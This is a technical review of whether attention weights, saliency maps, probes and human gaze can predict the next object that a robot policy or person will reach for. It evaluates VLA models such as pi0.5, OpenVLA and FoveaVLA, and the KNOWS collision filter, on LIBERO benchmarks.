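# Whether attention and other internal signals reveal an agent's next target

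## What would it mean to read an agent's next target from inside it?

An agent that acts step by step must at some point choose its next target, such as a cup on a table, a square on a board or a button on a screen. From outside, an observer can see the choice only once the agent starts to move, and sometimes only when it has nearly arrived. If the agent runs on a neural network, the observer can also record every number the network computes to produce an action. Researchers have searched those numbers for the upcoming choice in game-playing programs, robots and language models, partly because knowing the target early makes it easier to stop a robot before it picks up the wrong thing. Psychologists ask a related question about people, whose eyes may turn to an object before their hand moves toward it.

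A simulated robot arm is a convenient example. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced a benchmark that includes LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in which the arm faces the same objects in the same places and only the goal changes. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) lists the objects as a bowl, a plate, a stove, a wine bottle and its rack, a box of cream cheese and a cabinet with drawers. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate".

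The *policy* is the trained network that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For robots, Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the robot's own state (the position of its joints and gripper) and $A_t$ for a short run of upcoming motor commands, known as an action chunk.

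The *target* is the object, place or screen element at which the agent aims its next purposeful action. When a robot arm is told to put a bowl on a plate, the target is the bowl until the gripper holds it, and then the plate. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a study of attention in robot policies, also treats the grasp as the point where the target changes. The instruction stays the same throughout, so its words alone don't show which of the two is the target at a given moment.

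A *subgoal* is an intermediate state that the agent brings about on the way to its final goal, here having the bowl in the gripper. Tasks with different final goals can easily share a current target. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, three of which start with a reach for the bowl, which then goes on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. A signal that identified the current target perfectly would be the same for all three during the reach. A *readout* is any quantity that an observer computes from the agent's internals and uses to infer its target or plan.

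The policies in question are mostly *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Developers start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text, and train it further on recorded robot movements. Kadam and Parsa put most recent VLAs at three to seven billion parameters. Two models that recur in this research are OpenVLA, which is open-source, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 can write out a subtask in text before it acts. This gives an explicit subgoal, but the arm may not carry it out.

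### How to obtain a readout

VLAs are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens (patches of the image, fragments of words), represents each as a vector, and repeatedly mixes information between them. The mixing rule comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

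The network computes three vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key scores how well the two match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax then turns them into positive *attention weights* that sum to 1, and the token receives the values of the others mixed in those proportions. With $d_k = 64$, suppose the query of the word "bowl" has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of three image patches. Division by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first patch shows the bowl, about two thirds of the mix comes from that patch. An *attention head* is one of many parallel units that each compute their own weights; the original transformer had eight per layer.

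To get a readout, an observer adds up the attention weight on the image patches showing each object. The result depends on which tokens and which attention heads the observer uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, measured attention in π0.5 both from the words that name an object and from the tokens that produce the action. Attention from the words stayed high for distant objects, while attention from the action tokens fell with distance from the gripper. *Your Model Already Knows* logged every head in π0.5 over four episodes and kept the one with the most attention on the current target. Because choosing a head this way uses labelled examples, the head must be tested on fresh episodes, just as a trained classifier must.

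A *saliency map* is a picture that scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one for image classifiers from the gradient. If $S$ is the score of the output of interest and $I$ the image, the map is

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|,$$

the largest effect that a tiny change at pixel $(i,j)$ would have across the colour channels $c$. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. The weakness is that a tiny change in the direction of the gradient may correspond to nothing that could happen in a real image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred a small region around each location and measured how far the policy's raw action scores $\pi_u$ moved:

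$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \right\rVert^2,$$

with $I'_{ij}$ the image blurred around $(i,j)$. Both versions measure sensitivity, which is not quite the same thing as a target. As a Pong agent lined up a winning shot, the map of Greydanus and colleagues lit up around the agent's own paddle and hardly at all around the ball.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen fact from a frozen network's activations, the intermediate vectors the network computes. To train probes on π0.5, *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) feeds recorded observations through the policy, saves the activations at each layer, pairs them with labels, and fits a linear function that predicts the labels from the activations. The labels determine what the probe learns to predict. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*,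 Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) ran OpenVLA in LIBERO-Goal, checked at every step which of the ten goals the scene satisfied, and labelled each moment of an episode with the goal the robot went on to achieve. It would have been simpler to use the goal in the instruction as the label, but the probe would then have learned to predict the instruction.

### Predicting, explaining, causing

Suppose one of these readouts points to the bowl and the arm then picks up the bowl. People describe such a result in at least three ways: the signal predicted the target, it explains the choice, or it helped cause the arm to go there. Each claim needs different evidence.

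Testing whether a readout predicts the next target requires held-out episodes. The researcher fixes the readout on one set of episodes, applies it to others before the arm is clearly heading for one object, and counts how often it picks out the object the arm then goes for. All frames from an episode must stay in the same set, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Greydanus and colleagues reported that in Space Invaders the saliency map picked out a particular alien before the agent shot it. This suggests that the map can predict targets, but the evidence comes from watching videos of a few episodes and includes no hit rate.

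An explanation has to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the output. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls this property fidelity and describes a test of it that uses the board game Connect4. A player sees only the cells that an explanation method marks as important, and the experimenters count how often it still wins. For the arm, one could blur the patches that a map marks as decisive, blur the same number of other patches for comparison, and see which change sends the arm elsewhere. However, a blurred image is also unfamiliar, and the arm may go astray for that reason alone. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights pass such tests.

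Showing that a signal causes the agent's choice of target requires changing the signal itself while keeping the image and instruction the same. A saliency map cannot pass this test, however faithful it is, because an observer computes it afterwards and the policy never uses it. Attention weights and activations are part of the policy's computation, so they can be tested this way. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property but leaves open whether the network uses that property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) examines one remedy, which is to use the probe to remove or alter the property inside the network and observe the output. Another is *activation patching*, which means replacing some activations with those from another run, such as one with a different instruction, and checking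 whether the action changes.

Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then gave π0.5 the same instruction as before. Attention from the object's name moved to the object's new position, where it reached 6.4 times the image average in a test over nine objects. The arm still mostly went to the old position and reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 episodes, so attention predicted the target poorly. The researchers then blocked one route by which the instruction influences the action, in which image tokens read the instruction and action tokens then read the image. Reaches to the moved object fell from 29 to 0. When they instead blocked the route by which action tokens read the instruction directly, reaches rose to 64. Both routes therefore affect the choice, the first by steering the arm toward the moved object and the second by steering it away.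 With every object in its usual place, the two routes agree, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route, so tests using only that arrangement would not have revealed the conflict.

This is a good experiment, but it leaves open what causal role the measured attention weights play. Those weights run from the name to the image, whereas the cut blocks image tokens from reading the instruction, so the result shows only that the blocked route matters. Attention from the action tokens to the moved object barely changed when reaches rose from 29 to 64, so an observer watching that readout would have missed the improvement.

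A signal that predicts the agent's next target is enough for a warning system, even if the signal has no effect on what the agent does, but an engineer who wants to redirect the arm by editing the network needs a signal that helps cause the movement.

### When prediction comes cheap

If the instruction names the bowl and the robot nearly always obeys, any signal that encodes the instruction will seem to predict the robot's target. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations at the instruction tokens of π0.5 and of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The probes recovered the requested object almost without error, unsurprisingly, since the instruction enters the network at those tokens. On LIBERO-Object, a related set of tasks in which each scene has its own usual object, π0.5 completed 98.2% of episodes under the normal instructions, so a perfect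 copy of the instruction would have named the right target at least that often. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of trials and for the old one in 86.5%, so a perfect copy of the new instruction would have named the right target only about one time in eight.

The scene alone can also reveal the target. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5 still completed 64.9% of the original tasks on LIBERO-Object, but 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without any instruction succeeded in 44.6% of trials over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had the instruction. A probe will also use whatever correlates with its label. In an experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal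 and Detection* (2022), the activations did not contain the concept the probe was trained to detect. The probe scored about 50% when nothing else correlated with the concept, and its score rose as the researchers strengthened the concept's correlation with another feature.

Any readout therefore needs an *outside baseline*, a predictor that gets the scene, the instruction or past behaviour, but nothing from inside the policy. Srivastava and Aqlan built one from the features of a separate image network and a list of the words in the instruction. For a fair comparison, the baseline must predict at the same moment as the readout, because late in a reach the arm's position is enough to identify the target.

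The informative episodes are those in which the agent goes for something it was not told to. For example, an agent told to put the bowl on the plate may reach for the wine bottle instead. A readout that only copies the instruction would still give "bowl", while one tied to the actual choice should give "bottle", and do so early. But the wrong target can also be predictable without access to the agent's internals. In the trials of Jiang and colleagues, a rule that always guessed the scene's usual object would have been right 86.5% of the time for π0.5. The hardest test therefore uses cases where the same scene and instruction sometimes lead to one target and sometimes to another.

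### Scoring a warning

Alarms are usually evaluated by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Suppose three episodes in which the arm goes for the wrong object (the positives) get alarm scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four acceptable episodes get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four acceptable scores, and the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than three, so the positive case scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs and the AUROC is 0.83.

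Pooling unlike cases can inflate a probe's score. Srivastava and Aqlan switched the instruction mid-episode and tried to detect when OpenVLA failed to follow the change. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in anywhere from 0 of 24 episodes to 24 of 24, depending heavily on which task replaced which. A rule that used only the identity of the two tasks reached an AUROC of 0.87 on held-out episodes, compared with 0.94 for a probe on the network's last layer. Comparing only episodes with the same pair of tasks removes that advantage, and the rule drops to 0.50 and the probe to 0.88, while the outside baseline scores 0.87.

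A working alarm also needs a threshold, which the AUROC does not specify. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable episodes that the monitor flags. In the small example, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three bad episodes and flags one of the four acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but misses two of the three bad episodes.

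*Lead time* is the interval between the alarm and the last moment when someone can still prevent the action. If the gripper closes on the wrong object at step 60 and the arm takes four steps to halt, the last moment to intervene is step 56, and an alarm at step 40 has a lead time of 16 steps. An alarm at step 58 may raise the AUROC but comes too late to be useful. Action chunks also shorten lead time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 planned ten actions at a time and carried out five before taking a new observation, so a readout from the policy refreshed only once every five steps.

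## Does gaze come before action?

People usually look at an object shortly before they handle it, which is one reason researchers hope to find a similar signal in machines. In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) filmed three people as each made a cup of tea in a kitchen where someone had rearranged the utensils. A head-mounted camera recorded the scene and one eye, giving the direction of gaze to within about one degree. The researchers went through about 36,000 video frames and timed 137 actions, such as lifting the kettle or fitting its lid. On average, the eyes jumped to an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign of a hand movement toward it, and moved to the next object 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the current one. While someone was busy with an object, fewer than 5% of fixations (the pauses between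 eye jumps) fell on anything irrelevant.

The half second is an average, and for each of the three people the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so an observer could not count on that much notice for any single action. When an action involved turning or walking, the trunk began to move about 0.6 seconds before the eyes jumped to the object, which would have given an observer an earlier but vaguer clue. The lead disappeared on the one occasion when a plan changed abruptly. One man was putting the lid on a full kettle when someone pointed out that he was making tea for one, and his body, eyes and hands all changed course within a tenth of a second of each other.

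The length of gaze's lead also depends on whether it is measured to the start of the hand's movement or to contact. In a 2001 laboratory experiment, nine people grasped a bar, pressed a switch with its tip, sometimes steering around an obstacle, and put the bar back. Their gaze reached the place they were about to grip almost two seconds before the finger touched it, but the hand started moving at about the same time as the gaze arrived. Someone watching their gaze would therefore have had almost two seconds' notice before the contact, but almost no notice before the reach began.

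### Looks that do not give away the target

In the bar experiment, 82% of fixations fell within three degrees of one of five places that mattered for the task, but one of those places was the obstacle, which people looked at so they could avoid it. People therefore don't always look at something relevant because it is their target.

Land and colleagues sorted fixations by function. Some direct the hand to an object and so reveal the next contact. Others locate an object for later use, guide two objects together, or check a state such as the water level. One tea-maker's eyes passed over the box of sweeteners twice while he was looking around, and he picked it up 68 seconds after the second look. He also watched the water running into the kettle while adjusting the tap, and lifted the lid off the teapot while looking around the room.

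People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. In some trials of the bar experiment, people had to keep looking at a small light throughout. They gripped the bar as efficiently as before, but it hit the obstacle in 14% of these trials, which had never happened when they could move their eyes freely. Gaze evidently helps to control the movement, but these people selected and reached their targets without looking at them, so an eye tracker would not have revealed the targets.

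People's expectations also affect where they look. In *Anticipatory gaze in a reaching-and-grasping task when target movement direction is uncertain* (Ekladuce, Langridge and Marotta, 2026), people grasped a target that stood still for 2.5 seconds and then slid left or right. Once one direction had become more common, their gaze drifted that way before the target moved. The drift reflects a guess about which way the target will move more than a choice between objects. The timing of gaze also varies with the task. Scrafton, in *Familiarity in natural behaviour*, found longer delays between eye and hand, and more looks at irrelevant objects, in tea-making than in sandwich-making. Forde, Rusted and colleagues, in *The eyes have it*, describe a patient with a disorder of everyday action who made no advance glances to the objects he was about to use.

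### Inferring the intended object

Despite these exceptions, gaze can help predict a person's next target. *Int-HRL* describes an earlier experiment in which customers told a worker which ingredients to put in a sandwich. A classifier predicted the next ingredient with 76% accuracy from which ingredient the customer had looked at last, how often and how long they had looked at each one, and how long the first glance lasted. *Int-HRL* does not report how far in advance the classifier made these predictions.

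*Gaze-Guided 3D Hand Motion Prediction for Detecting Intent in Egocentric Grasping Tasks* (He, Zhang and Stienen, 2025) measures how much gaze improves predictions of hand movement. Fifteen people wearing eye-tracking glasses picked up everyday objects from a table. A network predicted the coming hand movement from the first part of the reach and the positions of the objects, and the researchers trained the same network with and without gaze. Gaze generally lowered the error, and it helped most when the network had seen only a few frames, as one would expect if the eyes reveal the object before the hand's path does.

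*Gaze2HOI* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one second of head-camera video, gaze and hand tracking to forecast the next second of movement. The system gives more weight to steady and recent looks, has a vision-language model write down the action and object intended for each hand, and then generates the movement. When a hand was about to make contact with an object, it scored 92.4% on the benchmark's measure of successful reaches, compared with 47.7% for the best competitor. The lead time is at most a second, and the hand may already be moving toward the object when the forecast begins.

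That gap overstates what gaze contributes. Two of the competitors also received gaze and scored only about 40%, so much of the improvement must come from the rest of the design. Ma and colleagues also scored methods that can produce several forecasts on the best of five. A helper acting in real time would have to pick one of the five before the outcome was known.

### Agents that see only part of the image

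Engineers can give a robot a substitute for gaze. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked while controlling a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. They trained a small network to predict that point from recent camera images and the instruction, then marked the predicted point with a crosshair on the image they gave to π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Average success over six tasks rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. When they removed the crosshair from the trained policy's input in a bowl-stacking task, success fell from 72% to 58%. This suggests that the policy was using the crosshair, though with 50 attempts per condition the difference could be chance. The small network is an outside baseline for predicting the robot's target, but unlike most baselines it can also influence the target, because the policy sees the crosshair.

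A stricter approach is to withhold most of the image. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an early example, AttentionAgent, for a car-racing game and a version of Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. The agent cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches and computes attention weights between them. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, the total vote for patch $j$ is

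$$v_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{ij}.$$

The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes and passes only their positions (20 numbers) to a 16-neuron controller with memory. An evolutionary algorithm tuned all 3,667 parameters, because keeping only the top ten patches rules out ordinary gradient training. The agent averaged 914 points in the racing game, where 900 counts as solved.

This design guarantees that the current action depends only on the ten selected positions and the controller's memory, whereas soft attention mixes in a little of every patch. Changing a discarded patch would leave the action exactly the same, as long as the same ten patches were selected in the same order. But the change could alter the selection, because discarded patches still help determine it. The memory may also retain information about an object that is no longer selected.

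The controller may ignore some of the selected patches, and the selection returns ten even when fewer are useful. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), a follow-up that selects object-like segments instead of square patches, reports that pieces of wall are selected when there are no fireballs on the screen, and suggests that the controller has to learn to disregard them. Tang and colleagues' agent also selected the player's portrait at the bottom of the Doom screen, and they suspect it used the portrait as a fixed point for judging distances. The fireballs, like the obstacle in the bar experiment, are things to avoid rather than targets. In the racing game, the selected patches did shift to an upcoming bend before the car turned, though Tang and colleagues did not count how often.

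### FoveaVLA

*FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot policy that explicitly outputs where to look next. Many robots carry a camera on the wrist for close-up detail, but FoveaVLA crops the detail it needs from one or two fixed cameras. At each query, it receives a low-resolution view of the whole scene and a sharp crop, and it outputs a chunk of 16 actions and a box for each camera. The robot carries out the first eight actions, which takes about half a second at 15 steps per second, and then takes new images. The box marks where the interaction should be when those images are taken, and determines the next crop.

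The box labels come from annotated recordings of people operating a robot. When the robot picks something up, the correct box is the smallest rectangle around the gripper and the object. When it places something, the box also includes the destination. A correct box therefore may not identify the target. If the gripper is on one side of the table and the requested marker is on the other, the rectangle around them may well contain other markers.

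Chen and colleagues scored the boxes on held-out recordings by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score 0.5. FoveaVLA averaged 0.465, nearly as good as the 0.492 of an object detector that was given the later image and the kind of action under way. Predicting half a second ahead seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. But the region may hardly move in half a second, so a rule that repeats the current box would be an informative baseline.

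Training gave these boxes a fixed meaning, so nobody has to search for an attention head that follows the target, as they would in an unmodified network. But because the network was trained to produce the boxes, their accuracy shows only that it can learn to predict where human operators interacted with objects. It does not show that the part of the network producing the actions relies on that prediction. A version of π0.5 without the box training scored 0.009, which shows that it could not output the region as a box, though its activations may still have contained the information.

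Within a single query, the box has no influence on the actions. An action head and a box head work from the same encoded observation, and a mask stops each from reading the other's output. In the notation used earlier, with $B_{t+8}$ for the box eight steps ahead,

$$\pi(A_t, B_{t+8} \mid o_t) = \pi(A_t \mid o_t)\, p(B_{t+8} \mid o_t).$$

Once the observation is fixed, the two outputs are independent. Suppose the instruction is "put the marker in the bowl", there are two identical markers, and the human operators took the left one 60% of the time. The action head starts from random noise and, if it has learned the demonstrations perfectly, goes left in 60% of attempts. The box head always outputs its most likely answer, which is the left marker. The two would then disagree in 40% of attempts, although neither output is a mistake. As the arm nears one marker, the observations indicate its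 target, so the two heads should agree. By then, an onlooker can also see where the arm is going.

The predicted box and the arm's movement could also disagree in unfamiliar scenes. In the recordings, the annotated region always matches the operator's movement, so training never penalises the heads for relying on different cues. The box might follow the wording of the instruction while the arm repeats a movement learned in training. Something similar happened with π0.5 in Zhang and colleagues' swapped scenes, where attention moved with the named object but the arm mostly went to the old place. Chen and colleagues compared the boxes with the human recordings, not with the objects that FoveaVLA's own arm then grasped, so it is unknown how often the box and the arm disagree.

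The box does affect what happens after the next query, because it determines what the policy sees in detail. With two colour cameras and no depth data, the policy completed 25.0% of 48 real-world trials without boxes, 31.3% when it learned to predict boxes but received no crops, and 66.7% with the crops. A wrong box could therefore cause a later error as well as predict one.

*Focus and Follow* (2026) computes the next allocation of image detail from the policy's own attention, including the attention of the part that generates actions, instead of using the separate box. This removes one source of disagreement, but the attention may still fall on something other than the target.

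## Does a robot policy's attention settle on the object it will reach for?

A filter that keeps a robot arm from hitting things must identify the object the arm is supposed to touch, so it can let the arm reach that object and steer it away from everything else. Earlier filters got the target from a separate vision-language model, which is too slow to run at every step, so they ran it only once, at the start of the episode. *Your Model Already Knows* presents a filter called KNOWS, which instead gets the target from attention that π0.5 already computes. π0.5 was not trained for this purpose, unlike FoveaVLA, which learned to output a box.

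### Finding a head that follows the target

To choose an attention head, the researchers ran π0.5 on four episodes, one from each of four tasks with an obstacle near the target. A separate filter with access to the simulator's true object positions prevented collisions, which could have disturbed the measurements. For each head, they measured how much attention the action tokens gave to the relevant object, which was the object to pick up during the reach and its destination afterwards. Head 3 of layer 12 had the highest average, and they used it in all their main tests. Only a few heads scored high. The wrist camera gave weaker signals than the main camera, perhaps because objects far from the gripper are often outside its view.

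Four episodes is a small sample for choosing among so many heads, but most of the later tests used other tasks, where a head that had done well by luck would probably have failed. A more serious problem is that the task determined which object counted as relevant, so a head that only tracks the instructed object would score as well as one that tracks the arm's next target whenever the arm follows the instruction.

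### From patches to objects

KNOWS next has to turn attention on patches into a score for each object. A segmentation network outlines the objects in the image. If $a_{p,t}$ is the attention on patch $p$ at time $t$, and object $i$ covers a fraction $f_{i,p}$ of that patch, the object's attention mass is

$$m_{i,t} = \sum_{p} f_{i,p}\, a_{p,t}.$$

Attention in a single frame is noisy, so KNOWS adds up the mass over the last $K$ frames and divides it by the object's visible area in pixels, $\alpha_{i,t}$, added up over the same frames:

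$$d_i = \frac{\sum_K m_{i,t}}{\sum_K \alpha_{i,t}}.$$

Suppose a plate has total attention of 0.30 over 900 pixels and a bowl has 0.20 over 300. The plate has more attention in total, but the bowl has twice as much per pixel (about 0.00067 versus 0.00033), so the bowl ranks first. Without dividing by pixel count, large or nearby objects would often rank first simply because they cover more patches.

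The density is an object's average attention per pixel, which can favour small objects. A spoon that lies entirely within the most attended patch gets that patch's full density, while the density of the bowl beside it is an average over all the patches the bowl covers. The spoon could therefore have the higher density even if the arm is reaching for the bowl.

KNOWS selects a target only if the highest density exceeds the second highest by at least a threshold $\delta$. In the example, the gap is 0.00033, so KNOWS would select the bowl if $\delta$ were 0.0002. With the same threshold, if the bowl's attention fell to 0.12, its density would be 0.0004 and the gap only 0.00007, so KNOWS would select no target. It then treats every object as an obstacle, including the one the arm needs to pick up. The researchers set $K$ and $\delta$ by trial, but the paper doesn't report either value or how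 often KNOWS selected no target.

Adding up several frames also delays the readout. Just after the grasp, the earlier frames still tilt the total toward the bowl, although the plate is now the target. The policy also ran only once every eight actions in the timing tests, so at 20 actions per second, new attention values arrived every 0.4 seconds.

Reading the attention added 0.8 milliseconds to a policy run of 243 milliseconds. The rest of KNOWS, mainly the segmentation, brought the added time per step to 49 milliseconds, just under the 50 milliseconds available.

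### Attention early in an episode

The researchers also tested whether attention was related to success. They recorded it in 80 episodes of longer tasks, 44 successful and 36 failed, without using it to control the arm. Attention density on the object the robot was supposed to pick up separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89 early in the episode, but 0.70 over whole episodes.

Early attention density on the destination, which was not yet relevant, scored 0.55, close to chance. So attention to just any object in the task doesn't predict success. But a measure of how concentrated the attention was, regardless of the object, scored 0.76, so general focus may explain part of the result. Early attention mass, not divided by area, scored 0.93, slightly better than density.

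The definition of "early" makes this hard to use as a warning. The window ended when the robot first picked something up or after a third of the episode, whichever came first, and nobody knows how long an episode will last until it is over. The window's length may also depend on the outcome. If the arm never picks anything up and the episode times out at 550 steps, the window covers the first 183, including a lot of unsuccessful searching. In a successful episode, the window ends by the first pick-up. A fixed window, such as the first 50 steps, would avoid both problems.

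Attention may instead mostly reflect how difficult a scene is. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a different kind of prediction. Bolla drew 16 possible action chunks from π0.5 at each decision, used a simulator to label the unsafe ones, and trained networks to predict those labels. The five networks that received the proposed actions had AUROCs between 0.778 and 0.864 over all decisions. A network that received only the state of the scene also scored 0.864. When the five networks had to rank different actions in the same state, their AUROCs fell to between 0.551 and 0.560. The high overall scores measured how dangerous the situation was and gave little indication of which action was safe.

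The same could be true of the attention result if some of the long tasks were much harder than others. Comparing only episodes with the same task and starting positions would help settle this. Even then, the result would link attention to success and only indirectly to the target, because a robot can attend to the right bowl, reach it and then drop it.

### What the collision tests show

The collision tests used SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (2025) that adds obstacles to LIBERO scenes. KNOWS encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid and computes a safety margin $h_j$ between the gripper and every obstacle $j$. It then changes the policy's motor command as little as possible, subject to

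$$h_j(t+1) \ge (1-\gamma_h)\,h_j(t),$$

with $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.2, for example, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth in one step. The arm stops if no command satisfies the condition. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

The baseline received the obstacle's true position at the start of each episode, placed one ellipsoid there and never updated it. The researchers also added a harder version of the benchmark in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. With no filter, the arm hit something in 48.5% to 95.0% of episodes, depending on the tasks and the obstacle. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision under each filter.

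| Tasks | Static, near target: baseline | KNOWS | Static, in path: baseline | KNOWS | Moving: baseline | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
| Object | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Goal | 9.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 |
| Long | 32.0 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 80.5 | 34.0 |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS reduced collisions by about 44 percentage points on average compared with the baseline. This is weak evidence about attention, though, because the baseline failed by continuing to avoid a place the obstacle had left, while KNOWS tracked every object as it moved. The researchers did not test the fair comparison, which would be a filter that tracks the obstacle equally well but gets the target's identity from the simulator.

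The results with static obstacles are more informative because tracking matters less. The baseline had fewer collisions in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a small margin. This is respectable for KNOWS, which had to infer information the baseline had from the start. On the long tasks, however, KNOWS did clearly worse. With an obstacle in the arm's path, it had collisions in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the baseline. It completed the task in 35.0% of episodes, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 47.0% with no filter.

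Errors in naming the target could explain this. If KNOWS names the wrong object, it stops protecting that object and keeps the arm away from the one it should reach for. The target changes more times in long tasks, so there are more chances for such errors. But the results don't separate the effect of these errors from the effects of tracking mistakes or the difficulty of moving around many obstacles at once.

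### When the arm goes for something else

The paper doesn't report how often the arm next approached the object that KNOWS identified, which would be the most direct test. Its appendix covers the mathematics of the filter and the method for extracting attention, but not which object KNOWS identified in episodes where the arm approached the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues did study such episodes with π0.5. In some tests they moved objects, and in others they kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. In the unchanged scenes, the gripper first closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes. In 157, it went to where the requested object had stood during training, though another object was now there.

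At the start of these episodes, attention from the requested object's name to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average. It was 2.3 times the average for the object the arm usually went to and 1.0 times for the location of the scene's original task. A monitor that predicted the arm's target from the most attended object would have chosen the requested object and been wrong almost every time. The object the arm usually went to still received above-average attention, so the attention weights may contain some information about it.

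These measurements are of attention from the words, whereas KNOWS uses attention from the action tokens in a single head. That head might do better, but attention from the action tokens fades with distance from the gripper, so it is weakest when an early prediction would be most useful.

### Attention over a two-part task

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared attention with the positions of the robot and the objects throughout an episode. They used LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks that typically have two subgoals, and averaged the attention from all action tokens at each step. In OpenVLA, the most attended patch was on the robot or a relevant object in 92% to 96% of steps, depending on which part of the episode they counted. In π0.5, the range was 62% to 63%.

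Because the robot counts as a hit, an attention map that always peaked on the gripper would score 100% without indicating the next target. Shi and colleagues don't give the percentage for objects alone, but they do report the intersection over union between the objects and the most attended tenth of the patches. It was only 0.13 to 0.15 for both policies, and 0.18 to 0.23 when they included the robot.

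Overlap can be low even when attention covers the whole object. If an image has 256 patches, the most attended tenth is 26 patches, so an object that covers five patches can score at most 5/26, or 0.19. Choosing 26 patches at random would give about 0.02 for the same object. The reported values may therefore be well above chance, but they don't show whether attention would distinguish the target from other objects.

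Attention also moved between objects as the task progressed. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention was stronger on the stove in the first half of the episode and on the pot in the second. Shi and colleagues used the midpoint of every episode to approximate when the subgoal changed. If the robot finished with the stove at step 60 of 200, the first half would include 40 steps in which it was already working on the pot.

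More importantly, an average over half an episode can't show whether attention moved to the pot before the arm did. Attention that followed the gripper would produce the same shift. Measuring lead time would require comparing the step at which attention settled on the pot with the step at which the arm turned toward it.

How closely attention follows objects also varies between policies. *GuidedVLA* (2026) reports that action tokens often spread their attention over irrelevant background, and adds a training objective that makes one head focus on the relevant objects. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) describes a small policy that first learns how actions change what the robot sees. In two example sequences, its attention followed the object, the gripper and the point of contact. Without that first training stage, attention was more diffuse and fell more often on the robot's body or unrelated parts of the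 scene. The paper presents these attention maps as qualitative probes and makes no causal claim. A head chosen in one policy may therefore have no counterpart in another.

### Blocking attention and editing the instruction

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the policies need to attend to the image. When they prevented π0.5's action tokens from attending to image tokens, success fell to 4% on LIBERO-Goal and to zero on the three other sets of tasks. When they blocked attention to the text instead, success stayed above 96% on three sets but fell from 93.5% to 39.0% on LIBERO-10. Blocking attention to only the words of the instruction left success on LIBERO-10 at 86.0%, so much of that loss involved the formatting tokens (a start marker and a line break).

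OpenVLA needed both the text and the image. With neither blocked, its success rate ranged from 58% to 75.5% across the sets. Blocking the text reduced it to zero on every set, and blocking the image reduced it to between 1% and 44%.

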